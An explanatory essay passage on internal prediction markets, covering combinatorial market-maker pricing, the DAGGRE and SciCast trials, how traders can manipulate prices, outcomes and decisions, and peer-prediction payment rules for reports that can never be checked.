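These five states are easy to count by hand, but nobody has found a method that is always fast with hundreds of events and conditions. Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem is #P-hard if a fast way to solve it would provide a fast way to solve every problem in that class. Chen and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even if traders can bet only that both of two events will happen or that at least one will. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to a family of other market-maker formulas, so changing the formula would probably not help.

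These proofs concern the worst case, and a small market can list every combination of outcomes. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, put the limit of that approach at about 20 linked yes-or-no events. That is enough for one product launch, but not for a firm that wants to link all its projects, as Google might have wanted to do with its 270 questions.

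### Getting round the computing problem

One solution is to allow only bets that the program can price quickly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is possible for knockout tournaments if people bet only on how far each team will advance. The program can also quickly price bets on ranges of dates, such as a bet that the product will ship between 10 May and 3 June, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible dates. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) proves that no method can do better. But a restriction that looks severe may not help. In a horse race, pricing is #P-hard even if people can bet only on a particular horse finishing in a particular position.

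A second solution is to assume that most events affect each other only indirectly. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it directly, together with the probability of each event given the outcomes of the events that point to it. If ten events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the network needs 19 probabilities, compared with 1,023 for a full list of states.

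The program divides the network into overlapping clusters of events. In the launch market, if sales depend on the supplier only through the launch date, one cluster contains the supplier and the launch, and the other contains the launch and sales. The probability of any combination is the product of the clusters' probabilities divided by the probability of what they share. After the tester's trade, for example, the chance that the supplier delivers, the product is on time and sales meet their target is

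0.40 × 0.455 / 0.65 = 28%,

where 0.40 is the chance of delivery and an on-time launch, 0.455 is the chance of an on-time launch and good sales, and 0.65 is the chance of an on-time launch.

A bet on the launch given the supplier falls within one cluster, so the program can update that cluster and pass the change to the others. A bet on sales given the supplier spans more than one cluster, and it would directly link two events that the network treats as connected only through the launch. Pennock and Xia, in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012), identified exactly which bets preserve a network's structure. For other bets, the organizer has to enlarge a cluster, refuse the bet or approximate it.

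Sun and colleagues added a way to track what each trader could lose, so that traders can make the most of limited funds. Suppose the tester raises the chance of an on-time launch to 80% if the supplier delivers and lowers it to 20% if the supplier fails. Each bet could cost her 91.6 units, and a simple program would set aside 183.3. But the supplier can't both deliver and fail, so she can never lose more than 91.6 in total. With 100 units she can afford both bets if the program takes this into account. To do so, it has to find the state in which she would have the least money, and Sun and colleagues proved that it can use the same clusters for this as for the probabilities.

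The program's speed depends much more on the size of the largest cluster than on the number of events. In tests on networks of 30 to 960 events, it ran easily when the largest cluster had about 11 events (about 2,000 combinations) and slowed noticeably at about 21 (two million). Sun and colleagues also simulated a market with 100 traders and 37 linked events. The program couldn't accept trades while it was updating prices, so it rejected 1.2% of them when they arrived at two a minute and 14.3% at 30 a minute. Google's employees made about 80 trades a day, so a firm would hardly notice the delay.

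The remaining option is to let the program quote approximate prices. Chen and colleagues give a method that does this for bets on rankings, such as the order in which ten projects will finish, and still limits the sponsor's loss. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, but the program keeps only a 10-by-10 table of the chance that each project will finish in each place. After a trade, it multiplies the relevant entries by exp(*q*/*b*), where *q* is the number of securities sold, and then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1.

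If the program only approximates prices, errors in its probabilities may let a clever trader repeatedly buy from it at one price and sell the same thing back at a higher one. Exact pricing avoids this risk. Hanson lists the danger of the sponsor becoming a "money pump" among the problems a designer has to solve. With play money, the sponsor would lose no cash, but the leading trader might be the best programmer rather than the best forecaster.

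### What trials have found

Polk and colleagues ran the first tests in the laboratory, where groups of Caltech students traded in three kinds of market. Information was spread among the students much as the designers expected it to be in the Middle East market. One kind of market offered only separate events, while the other two allowed combinations, one by matching traders' orders and the other by using Hanson's automated market maker. Both combinatorial markets did better than the separate ones, though Polk and colleagues don't say by how much. They chose the market maker for the Middle East market because it performed well in these tests. The Pentagon cancelled the project in July 2003, before trading began, after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

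*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009) describes a wider comparison that also included isolated people paid by a scoring rule, and two ways of combining their reports. Its larger setting had six people and eight events, or 256 states. Hanson writes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments have confirmed that the method is feasible and accurate. However, he invented the method, and a few students facing eight events designed by the experimenters are very different from a firm. The comparison with pooled individual reports matters more to a firm than the comparison with separate markets, because pooled reports easily beat the market in Hewlett-Packard's urn experiment.

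Two larger trials were open to the public. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for both, and Hanson and his colleagues at George Mason University ran them. In DAGGRE, people forecast foreign events, and in its successor, SciCast, they forecast developments in science and technology. The details come from slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, and by Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), *SciCast*:

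| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2011 to May 2013 | Opened around the end of 2013, closed by January 2016 |
| Questions | About 100 at a time | About 800 |
| People | About 300 a month | More than 10,000 in all |
| Rewards | $3,000 a month, shared out by activity | Mainly points, with prizes for accuracy from November 2014 |

In DAGGRE, someone who thought that Syria's use of chemical weapons would draw in foreign armies could raise the forecast chance of foreign intervention on the assumption that the weapons were used. George Mason University (2014) gives the example of SciCast forecasters linking cherry production to the number of honeybees. If they raised their estimate of how many colonies would die over the winter, the program would automatically lower the forecast for cherries.

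George Mason University also reported that the SciCast method did 40% better than a simple average of people's forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. IARPA made the weaker claim that independent testing found SciCast better than existing benchmarks by "up to 40%". Neither figure is good evidence that trading on combinations improves forecasts. The geopolitical test was presumably DAGGRE. When Hanson announced its conditional trading in *Combo Markets, Live!*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that people had been able to make ordinary trades for a year but conditional ones for only a month. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from the ordinary market, which rewards good forecasters with more points and so gives them more influence than a simple average does.

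It is also unclear how often people used the new feature. Laskey and colleagues report about 200 forecasts a day on SciCast, but don't separate conditional forecasts from ordinary ones. Even if all of them had been conditional, each question would have averaged only one forecast every four days, and each pair of questions far fewer. Badges and thank-you notes had little effect on activity. Small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes, but paying people per trade gives them no particular reason to trade well. In November 2014, SciCast began a four-month contest with $2,250 in gift cards for each of the 15 best forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the project stopped after it lost its main IARPA funding.

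The organizers also had to restrict the combinations, so DAGGRE allowed a conditional forecast only if the events were close together in its network. Hanson and colleagues considered letting users add links, but each new link can enlarge a cluster and slow the program for everyone. One of their ideas was to require users to remove a link whenever they added one. That would protect the program's speed, but a newcomer with good evidence for a new link might have to work out which existing link mattered least.

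Recent work on combinatorial designs has mostly been theoretical. *ParlayMarket* (2026) proposes an automated market maker for parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) uses a combinatorial LMSR as part of a larger proposal. Neither design was tested inside a firm. Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that several hundred organizations were using prediction markets, mostly simple ones with one market for each number. There seems to be no public account, from then or since, of a firm running a combinatorial market among its own staff.

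A firm could try a small market in combinations of events with little computing power or subsidy. Ten yes-or-no events related to a single launch have 1,024 possible joint outcomes, which any office computer can list in full, and the sponsor's greatest loss at *b* = 100 is 693 units of play money. Finding enough informed traders would be harder. Ten events form 45 pairs, and a few dozen employees would probably trade on only a handful of them.

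Pairs of events that nobody has linked through trading could mislead the director. If all the states start out equally likely, the events start out unrelated, so the chance of shipping on time is the same whether or not the supplier delivers, until somebody makes a trade that links the two. The director might think his employees have decided that the supplier doesn't matter, when nobody has thought about it. The organizer can reduce this risk by showing the number of trades behind each conditional price, and by asking the engineer and the tester to fill in the most important links before the market opens.

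## Traders who can move the price, the outcome or the decision

People who trade on their own firm's launch can influence the price, the launch itself or decisions based on the price. The lead may want the director to see a particular price and trade accordingly. The engineer and the tester can speed up or delay the launch. If the director uses prices to choose between two plans, a trader can influence his choice and therefore which of her own bets will count.

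### Moving the price

The lead can sell shares in "late" to make her project look healthy, but this raises the profit of whoever corrects the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can make prices more accurate.

Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard model of stock trading in which some traders know what a security is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. They add a manipulator who wants the price to end up near a private target. If the other traders know which way the manipulator leans, they allow for it, and the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading still pushes the price away from the truth. Informed traders profit from this, so more people find it worthwhile to learn the truth.

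The effect is easy to work out if the manipulator's unpredictable orders simply add to everyone else's. Say the value of "late" typically differs from the opening price by 20 points, and random orders typically add up to 100 securities in one direction or the other. If *n* people know the true value, each earns 20/((*n* + 1)√*n*) units on average, and the price typically misses by 20/√(*n* + 1) points. Suppose that finding out takes work nobody would do for less than four units. Two people will do it, because a third would cut everyone's profit to 2.9. A manipulator who trebles the random orders also trebles the profits:

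| Situation | Random orders | People who find out | Typical error of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 100 | 2 | 11.5 points |
| Manipulator, anyone can find out | 300 | 5 | 8.2 points |
| Manipulator, only two people can find out | 300 | 2 | 11.5 points |
| Same, and those two can't afford larger trades | 300 | 2 | 18.1 points |

The last row most resembles a small market inside a firm, and its error of 18 points is little better than having no market. Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias, *Rah Price Manipulators*, limits the argument to real-money markets in which almost anyone can trade. He expects such a market to become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate it. Most internal markets meet neither condition. The people most tempted to manipulate the launch price are the ones who know most about the launch, so when they trade to mislead, the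 market loses their information.

Equal allotments of play money do limit the lead's influence on the price. If she and four team-mates each spend all 100 of their units against "late" in an LMSR market with *b* = 100, they can push the price of "late" from 0.50 down to 0.003. Two testers can then bring it back to 0.80 for a total of 161 units, and will make a net gain of 547 if the product is late. But if the team trades an hour before the director's meeting, he will see the false price unless the testers correct it first. He could guard against this by using the average price over several days, or by closing the market at an unpredictable time.

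Early laboratory tests mostly found that manipulators failed. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, a security paid one of three amounts. Each half of the traders knew a different amount that it wouldn't pay, so together they knew the answer. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) explains that the others expected the upward pressure and allowed for it. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added outsiders who had to forecast a security's value from its prices, much as the director does. Some traders earned more if the outsiders made a particular forecast. These traders tried to move the price, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate.

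Deck and colleagues thought these tests were too weak. The manipulators had paid for their own bad trades, and because several shared the same aim, each did better by letting the others bear the losses. In the new experiment, eight traders began each round with 300 units and a private hint that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 rounds they faced a single manipulator, who knew the truth and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator did not bear any trading losses and earned up to $12.50 a round, depending only on how much money outside forecasters put on the wrong answer.

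Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when the traders had more money. With a manipulator, it was 0.02. Each figure comes from a single session, and Deck and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulator. Still, like this manipulator, a project lead cares what the director believes and hardly at all about play money. She won't usually have a third of the market's money, but her team will if it supplies four of the twelve traders.

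The manipulators mostly affected completed trades, and unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative. A director could look at these offers in an auction like Google's, but not in a market run by an automated market maker, which has none.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody is manipulating the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found in an experiment that managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present, and that merely suspecting manipulation led managers to choose worse policies. Someone who dislikes the launch price may therefore be able to undermine it without moving it, by spreading a rumour that the testers are colluding against the project.

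A trader with no outside stake may also mislead others for profit. She could push the price the wrong way, let colleagues follow her, and then earn more by correcting it. Or she could wait for others to reveal what they know. In the earlier example, the engineer knows which part is coming and the tester knows which part the software works with. If the engineer reveals the part first, the tester can take the whole profit on the launch, so each would rather let the other trade first.

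Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested in the laboratory whether traders delay or bluff. When people traded in a fixed order, those whose information was useful only when combined with others' delayed more, and prices took longer to reflect what they knew. Theory had predicted that they would bluff more, but they didn't. Markets with a fixed order were also more accurate than those where people could trade at any time. A firm with a dozen informed employees could copy this by having them trade in turn.

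### Changing the outcome

After buying 138.6 "late" securities, the tester collects 138.6 units if the launch slips and nothing if it doesn't. She also decides when to report the faults she finds. If holding a report back until the last week would raise the chance of a delay by ten percentage points, it would also raise her expected payoff by 13.9 units.

The LMSR limits this kind of profit. Someone who could guarantee a delay would buy "late" and push its price towards 1, gaining at most *b* · ln(1/starting price). The reward for sabotage is therefore largest on the projects that look safest. With *b* = 100, the maximum gain is 69 units if "late" starts at 0.50 and 300 if it starts at 0.05.

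Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, wrote what they believed to be the first formal analysis of the problem. Their traders disagree about whether a project will meet its deadline, trade with one another, and can then spend effort helping or hindering it. Each unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds of success by the same amount, and extra effort costs more and more. A trader stops when the cost of a little more effort equals

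(*π* − *p*)/*A*,

where *π* is the trader's own estimate of success, *p* is the market price and *A* measures dislike of risk. People who think the price is too low have bought "on time" and help the project. People who think it is too high hinder it. The more they disagree with the price, the harder they try.

Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of an on-time launch at 50% and 6%, and the price settles at 20%. The optimist is 30 points from the price and the pessimist 14. If the burden of extra effort rises in proportion to effort, the optimist works about twice as hard to help the launch as the pessimist does to hinder it. Nearly two thirds of their combined effort cancels out, which is a pure loss to the firm, and the rest slightly improves the project's chances. In this two-person case, when the price is above 50%, the pessimist works harder and the net effect is slightly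 harmful.

The price is still a correct forecast in this model because traders take the tampering into account, so the director sees an accurate figure for a project that the market has changed. Ottaviani and Sørensen did not measure how large this change might be and left that to later research. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, study two traders who may have to pay to influence the event and may have outside stakes in it.

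A firm can choose payment rules that never reward harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules have this property. For a yes-or-no launch, the rule must pay a forecaster at least as much when the product ships on time as when it is late, whatever she has reported. The quadratic rule fails this test because a lead who reports a 20% chance of shipping on time earns more from a late launch. With *b* = $1,000, paying her an extra $1,000 whenever the product ships on time would ensure that she never earns more from a delay, whatever she reports. The rule stays proper because the extra payment doesn't depend on her report.

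The drawback is that paying many forecasters this way is expensive. The sponsor's maximum loss in an LMSR market doesn't depend on the number of traders, but each trader who could delay the launch needs a separate bonus for punctuality. Shi and colleagues proved that with *n* forecasters, a harmless rule costs, in the worst case, about *n* times as much as an ordinary one.

Many firms already pay something like that bonus. An engineer who would get $1,000 for an on-time launch, and holds 138.6 "late" securities that each pay ten cents if it slips, is still $986 worse off if it does. The firm only has to keep market holdings well below what people stand to gain from success, for example by capping each person at 50 securities. The cap weakens the forecast, however. With *b* = 100, the tester could raise "late" only from 0.50 to 0.62, and it would take three people buying up to the cap to reach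 0.80. Forbidding the project team to buy "late" would be worse, because they have the best evidence of a delay.

At the stakes firms have used, ordinary bonuses probably distort work more than markets do. Holders of "on time" securities have the same reason to ship too early as Jensen's managers with sales targets, but they stand to gain much less money.

Collusion could be a more serious problem than sabotage by one person. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses two people who together decide the outcome. Suppose the engineer and the tester are each responsible for half of a milestone, and a security pays 1 unit if both halves are finished, half a unit if one is, and nothing if neither is. Each knows privately how her own half is going. The engineer trades first in an LMSR market with *b* = 100 that opens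 at 0.50.

If the engineer moves the price to 0.80 and finishes her half, the tester can finish the other half and push the price to 1. The engineer then gains 47.0 units and the tester 22.3. The tester could also earn 22.3 by leaving her half undone and moving the price to 0.50, so 0.80 is the highest price the engineer can set without giving the tester a reason to spoil the milestone. If the engineer thinks the tester's half is probably going badly, she moves the price to 0.20 instead, both leave their work unfinished, and they split the same total profit. Either way the final price is exactly right, and the director could infer only whether the engineer expected the tester's half to go well.

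The outcome is better if there is a chance that the tester won't trade and will just do her work honestly. The engineer then has to predict how that work will turn out, so the engineer's price becomes informative. But the tester has to be quite unlikely to trade, with a chance below 20% under the LMSR even in the most favourable case, according to the fuller version, Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game*.

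In this deliberately unfavorable model, two people fully control the outcome and lose nothing if they fail. A launch bonus would rule out the agreement to fail, and nobody in a team of twenty controls half the result. The danger is greatest for small internal milestones, where the people who know enough to trade also do the work.

### Steering the decision

The director may want to use prices to make a choice as well as to learn whether he is on schedule. Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose in 1999. The firm opens a market for each option to forecast the result of taking it. After the firm chooses, it settles the bets on the chosen option and cancels the rest.

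Cancelling bets gives traders a reason to lie. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with noticing this in 2010 and illustrate it with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The same thing can happen in the launch.

Suppose the director is deciding whether to switch suppliers. The market puts the chance of shipping on time at 60% with the current supplier and 80% with the new one. The tester agrees with the 60%, but she knows the new supplier is unreliable and the 80% should be 40%. If she corrects it, the director keeps the current supplier, the firm cancels her trade, and she earns nothing for preventing the mistake.

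She can do better by correcting the 80% to 40% and also pushing the other price down from 60% to 30%. The director then picks the option priced at 40%. The firm cancels her false trade, so she loses nothing on it, and with *b* = 100 her honest trade earns her 38.2 units on average. The product now has a 40% chance of shipping on time, when the other option would have given it 60%.

An engineer who knows that the 60% was right could move the price back and earn 19.2 units on average if the director then kept the old supplier, so the trick is safest for whoever trades last.

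Chen and colleagues proved that no payment rule can remove the problem if the director always picks the option that looks best, since nobody has a reason to be accurate about an option the director is sure to reject. The director has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide the payments on the chosen option by the chance it had. They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one randomly picked question per exam and scales up the marks for questions that were less likely to be picked, so that students have no reason to neglect any question.

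Suppose the director takes the better-looking option 90% of the time. If the tester reports honestly, the director switches only 10% of the time, but her bets on switching count tenfold when he does. She therefore gains an average of 0.1 × 10 × 38.2 = 38.2 units from them, the same as if he were certain to switch. Pushing the other price down to 30%, which used to help her, now costs her 19.2 units on average.

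The remedy becomes risky for traders when the director rarely takes the option that looks worse:

| Chance that he switches | Average chance of shipping on time | Tester's result if he switches and the launch is late | Tester's result if he switches and it is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +220 | −139 |
| 10% | 58% | +1,099 | −693 |
| 1% | 59.8% | +10,986 | −6,931 |

An employee who starts with 100 units can't cover such losses, and the sponsor's possible loss grows in the same way. The director also has to accept the result when the dice land on the supplier he thinks is worse. He can set the odds after seeing the final prices, as long as each option keeps some chance. But traders have to believe that he will use those odds, and a director who has promised customers a date may find it hard to commit to that.

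A manager with a single adviser can avoid the lottery by asking only for a recommendation. If he pays the tester $500 when the product ships on time, whichever supplier he uses, she does best by naming the one she thinks more reliable. But he won't learn whether the chance of shipping on time with that supplier is 60% or 20%.

Other researchers have tried to make the remedy easier to use. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that forecasters can trade securities instead of submitting scored reports. Average payments stay the same, though the actual amounts may vary differently. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. This removes their incentive to influence the choice, so the director can take the option he prefers. The method seems best suited to forecasters who know the same things, because a tester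 who knows more than her rivals about the new supplier would still gain if the director switched.

All of these designs assume that traders don't care which option wins. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a design for people who have both information and preferences. Participants first forecast each option's effects on outsiders, then buy votes at a rising price, and a lottery weighted by the votes picks the option. Forecast payments are divided by the option's chance of being picked, which removes the incentive to vote for an option because you have bet on it. With two options, the result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit at stake grows relative to any one person's interest. That condition fits a launch poorly, because the lead's interest may be one of the largest.

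### Forecasts that don't measure effects

Conditional prices can mislead the director even when every trader is honest. Suppose he asks whether adding five engineers would help a project ship on time. Half of the firm's projects are sound and half are in trouble. The engineers would raise a sound project's chance of shipping on time from 80% to 90% and a troubled one's from 20% to 30%. But the director can usually tell which projects are in trouble, and he adds engineers to 80% of those and only 20% of the sound ones. Traders who know these rates, but not which kind of project they are pricing, would put the chance at 42% with the engineers and 68% without them. The director could wrongly conclude that the engineers would hurt the project.

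Traders who can't tell the projects apart should price "on time if he adds engineers" at 42% and "on time if he doesn't" at 68%. Both prices are correct forecasts, and the securities will pay out at those rates. But the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of adding engineers, because the director's decision is itself evidence about the project. Anyone who read it that way would conclude that adding engineers does serious harm.

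Hanson has acknowledged this bias for years. He argues that it arises when the decision-makers know something the traders don't, and he suggests letting the decision-makers trade too, making clear when the decision will be made, and making some decisions at random. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight pressed the objection against futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt the policies such markets favour. Dynomight's post, *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, argued that the problem remains even if the prices determine the decision. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

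The timing of the director's decision matters in this dispute. Suppose a test next week will show whether a new part gives the product a 90% or a 10% chance of shipping on time, and the two results are equally likely. The old part gives a 60% chance. Traders who expect the director to wait for the test will price "on time if he uses the new part" at 90% today, because he will use it only if it passes. If he acts on today's prices, he will choose a part with a 50% chance over one with a 60% chance. If he announces that he will decide after the test, and does, the prices that day will be right.

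Letting the director trade on what he knows helps less if his trades are too small to move the price, or if he would rather not reveal his opinion. Assigning engineers by lottery is more dependable. If the firm settles the engineer bets only for projects where a coin toss decided who got engineers, the prices become 60% with engineers and 50% without, which shows the true ten-point effect. The same randomness stops traders from steering the choice, but to measure the effect, the director must ignore his own knowledge as well as the prices.

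A firm that makes dozens of similar small choices a year, such as which features to test first, can make a few of them at random without much harm, but a director with one launch and one supplier to choose probably can't. He could still use the market to forecast how the launch will go under the plan he has already chosen.

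## Rewarding reports that can never be checked

The director can check a forecast of the launch against the actual launch date, but no later event will show how much the tester contributed to the project or whether a colleague's design is sound. Scoring rules and ordinary markets need an outcome, so they don't work for these questions, and the director can only compare what different people tell him.

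Suppose the director asks two engineers to review a design and pays each $100 if their verdicts match. Half of the firm's designs are sound. A reviewer forms a good impression of a sound design 85% of the time and of a flawed one 45% of the time, so 65% of all impressions are good. A reviewer with a poor impression still thinks there is a 54% chance that her colleague has a good one. She therefore does better by saying "good", and the director doesn't learn of her poor impression.

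### Predicting a colleague's verdict

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed a different payment, called peer prediction, and its worked example uses these same probabilities. Each reviewer only has to say "good" or "poor". The firm turns her verdict into a forecast of what the other reviewer will say, and pays her for that forecast using a proper scoring rule. It calculates that a reviewer with a good impression should expect her colleague to say "good" 71% of the time, and one with a poor impression 54% of the time.

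Suppose it pays $150 plus $100 times the logarithm of the probability that her verdict gave to her colleague's:

| Her verdict | Forecast that her colleague says "good" | Pay if colleague says "good" | Pay if colleague says "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | $116 | $26 |
| "Poor" | 54% | $88 | $73 |

A reviewer with a poor impression expects $81 for saying so and $74 for saying "good", if her colleague is honest. One with a good impression expects $90 for saying so and $83 for saying "poor". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since neither reviewer can gain by lying while the other tells the truth. Under the scoring rule, a reviewer's expected payment is highest when the firm's forecast of her colleague's verdict matches her own, and her honest verdict makes the firm enter that forecast. The one condition is that different impressions lead her to different forecasts of her colleague's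 verdict, which is true except by coincidence.

The firm has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% to do this. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past reviews, and letting a reviewer who disagrees state her own figures before she sees the design. A reviewer who knows something about her colleague is harder to deal with. If she has heard that the other engineer loves this kind of design, she will use that in choosing her verdict, and no payment formula can separate her opinion of the design from what she knows about him. Miller and colleagues, who recognize this as Prendergast's yes-man problem, recommend asking about each relevant matter separately. A firm can also keep reviewers from knowing whose verdict will determine their pay.

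Peer prediction also gives only a weak reason for honesty. In the example, a reviewer with a poor impression gains about $7 by reporting it. If the designer is her friend and the reviewer would pay $50 to give a kind verdict, the firm has to multiply the stakes by more than seven to keep her honest. Her pay for saying "good" would then vary by about $655 depending on what her colleague says.

### When everybody says "good"

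The larger problem is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both reviewers always say "good", each earns $116, compared with an average of $87 when both are honest. Neither gains by switching, because saying "poor" when the other says "good" pays only $88. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, since the verdicts no longer depend on the design. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium of peer prediction.

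Reviewers can drift into such an equilibrium without planning to. Suppose they judge designs on a fine scale, report "good" if their impression is above some cut-off and "poor" otherwise, and are paid when their reports match. If the cut-off is a little above average quality, a reviewer whose impression falls exactly on it will expect her colleague's to be lower, nearer the average, so "poor" is the likelier match. She says "poor", and so do others in her position, which moves the cut-off up. The next borderline reviewer has even more reason to say "poor". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that when reviewers are simply paid for agreeing, a balanced cut-off is usually unstable, while a consensus that ignores quality is stable.

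Miller and colleagues suggest funding each reviewer's pay out of another's, so that the group can't gain by colluding. They also suggest choosing which reviewers to compare only after the reports are in. These measures remove the extra profit from saying "good" every time, but if everybody does so, they still earn as much on average as they would by doing the work honestly. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings went further with rules that pay a reviewer most for agreeing with most, but not all, of their peers. These rules need at least four people.

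In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested such rules on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Players imagined being children visiting one of two types of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet. A clown then asked what it was, and paid each player according to everybody's claims. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds without talking, but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

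| Payment rule | If all claim the same sweet | If all are honest | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform claims pay more | $1.20 or $1.50 | $0.91 | Most settled on an uninformative equilibrium |
| Uniform claims pay less | $0.15 | $0.50 | They avoided uniform claims, but weren't honest either |
| No peer prediction | – | – | Most were consistently honest |

(The amounts are the researchers' illustrations of each type of rule. A further rule, under which uniform claims weren't an equilibrium at all, also failed to produce honesty.)

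The experiment covered 413 group games and 411 in which one person played alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than scheming. However, the people who played alone had nothing to gain by lying, unlike a project lead or her friends. A firm can't count on such honesty, so the comparison makes peer prediction look worse than it might in an office. But colleagues who review each other every quarter have more chances to coordinate than strangers who can't talk.

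Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions an experiment in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, but says there is compelling evidence that they matter.

### Answers more common than people expect

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a rule in 2004 that doesn't require the firm to know any probabilities in advance. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

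ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn money for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the director asks a large group of engineers about the design, and their chances of a good impression are the same as before. Those with a poor impression predict that 46% of the group will say "poor", and those with a good impression predict 29%. If the design is flawed, 55% will say "poor", but the average prediction will be only 37% because the engineers with good impressions pull it down. At $100 a unit, engineers who say "poor" earn $38 each and those who say "good" lose $30. If the design is sound, those who say "good" earn $22 and those who say "poor" lose $73.

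An engineer with a poor impression thinks there is a 79% chance that the design is flawed, so she expects to gain about $15 by saying "poor" and to lose $19 by saying "good". Her impression is evidence about everyone else's, so she should always expect her view to be more common than the group predicts. This is why the rule can reward an unpopular opinion. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier study by Prelec and Sebastian Seung that used the method to find the right answer even when most people were wrong.

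*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports on questionnaires that asked people whether they recognized brand names, scientific terms and other items. A third of the items didn't exist. People who claimed to know the invented ones scored badly, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. Gao and colleagues describe another study, in which psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices. More of them admitted to such practices when the survey used the truth serum.

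These results are better than those from the sweets game, but respondents to a one-off survey can hardly coordinate. Few would work through the formula either, so they may just have believed that honest answers paid better. A firm that used the method every year would have to maintain that belief among people who could compare their payments. The method also needs a large group and two answers from each person, so it is better suited to a staff survey than to judging a design that only three people understand.

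### Agreement beyond chance

When reviewers judge many designs, the firm can estimate how often they would agree by chance and pay only for agreement above that level. One such simple rule pays a reviewer $100 when her verdict on a design matches her colleague's verdict on it, and deducts $100 when it matches her colleague's verdict on a different design.

If a reviewer with a poor impression of a design says "poor", she matches an honest colleague 46% of the time on that design and 35% of the time on others, so she gains $11 on average. If she says "good", she matches 54% of the time on that design and 65% of the time on others, so she loses $11 on average. A reviewer who calls every design "good" gets nothing, because if her colleague does the same, they match just as often on different designs as on the same one.

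*Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule with a similar effect, which pays more for agreement on unpopular answers. The rule is easy to explain, and Kamble and colleagues think the complexity of earlier rules is one reason few organizations use them. In a test on Mechanical Turk, the new rule produced significantly more honest play than the best earlier rule for the same setting.

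These rules still can't tell a careful verdict from a shared shortcut. Suppose half of the designs come with polished slides. The reviewers could say "good" about those and "poor" about the rest, without reading any of them:

| Rule | Both honest | Both always say "good" | Both judge by the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for matching | $63 | $100 | $100 |
| Peer prediction | $87 | $116 | $95 |
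| $100 for matching, less chance | $8 | $0 | $50 |

Under the rule that corrects for chance, reviewers earn the most when both judge by the slides, because they see the same slides but form their own impressions of the design. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that this problem affects a range of peer prediction rules. If the firm can check some verdicts against the truth, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium under these rules takes at least as many checks as making honesty pay without comparing peers. A firm that can afford back-checks should therefore probably rely on them and use peer comparison only for questions that nobody can check.

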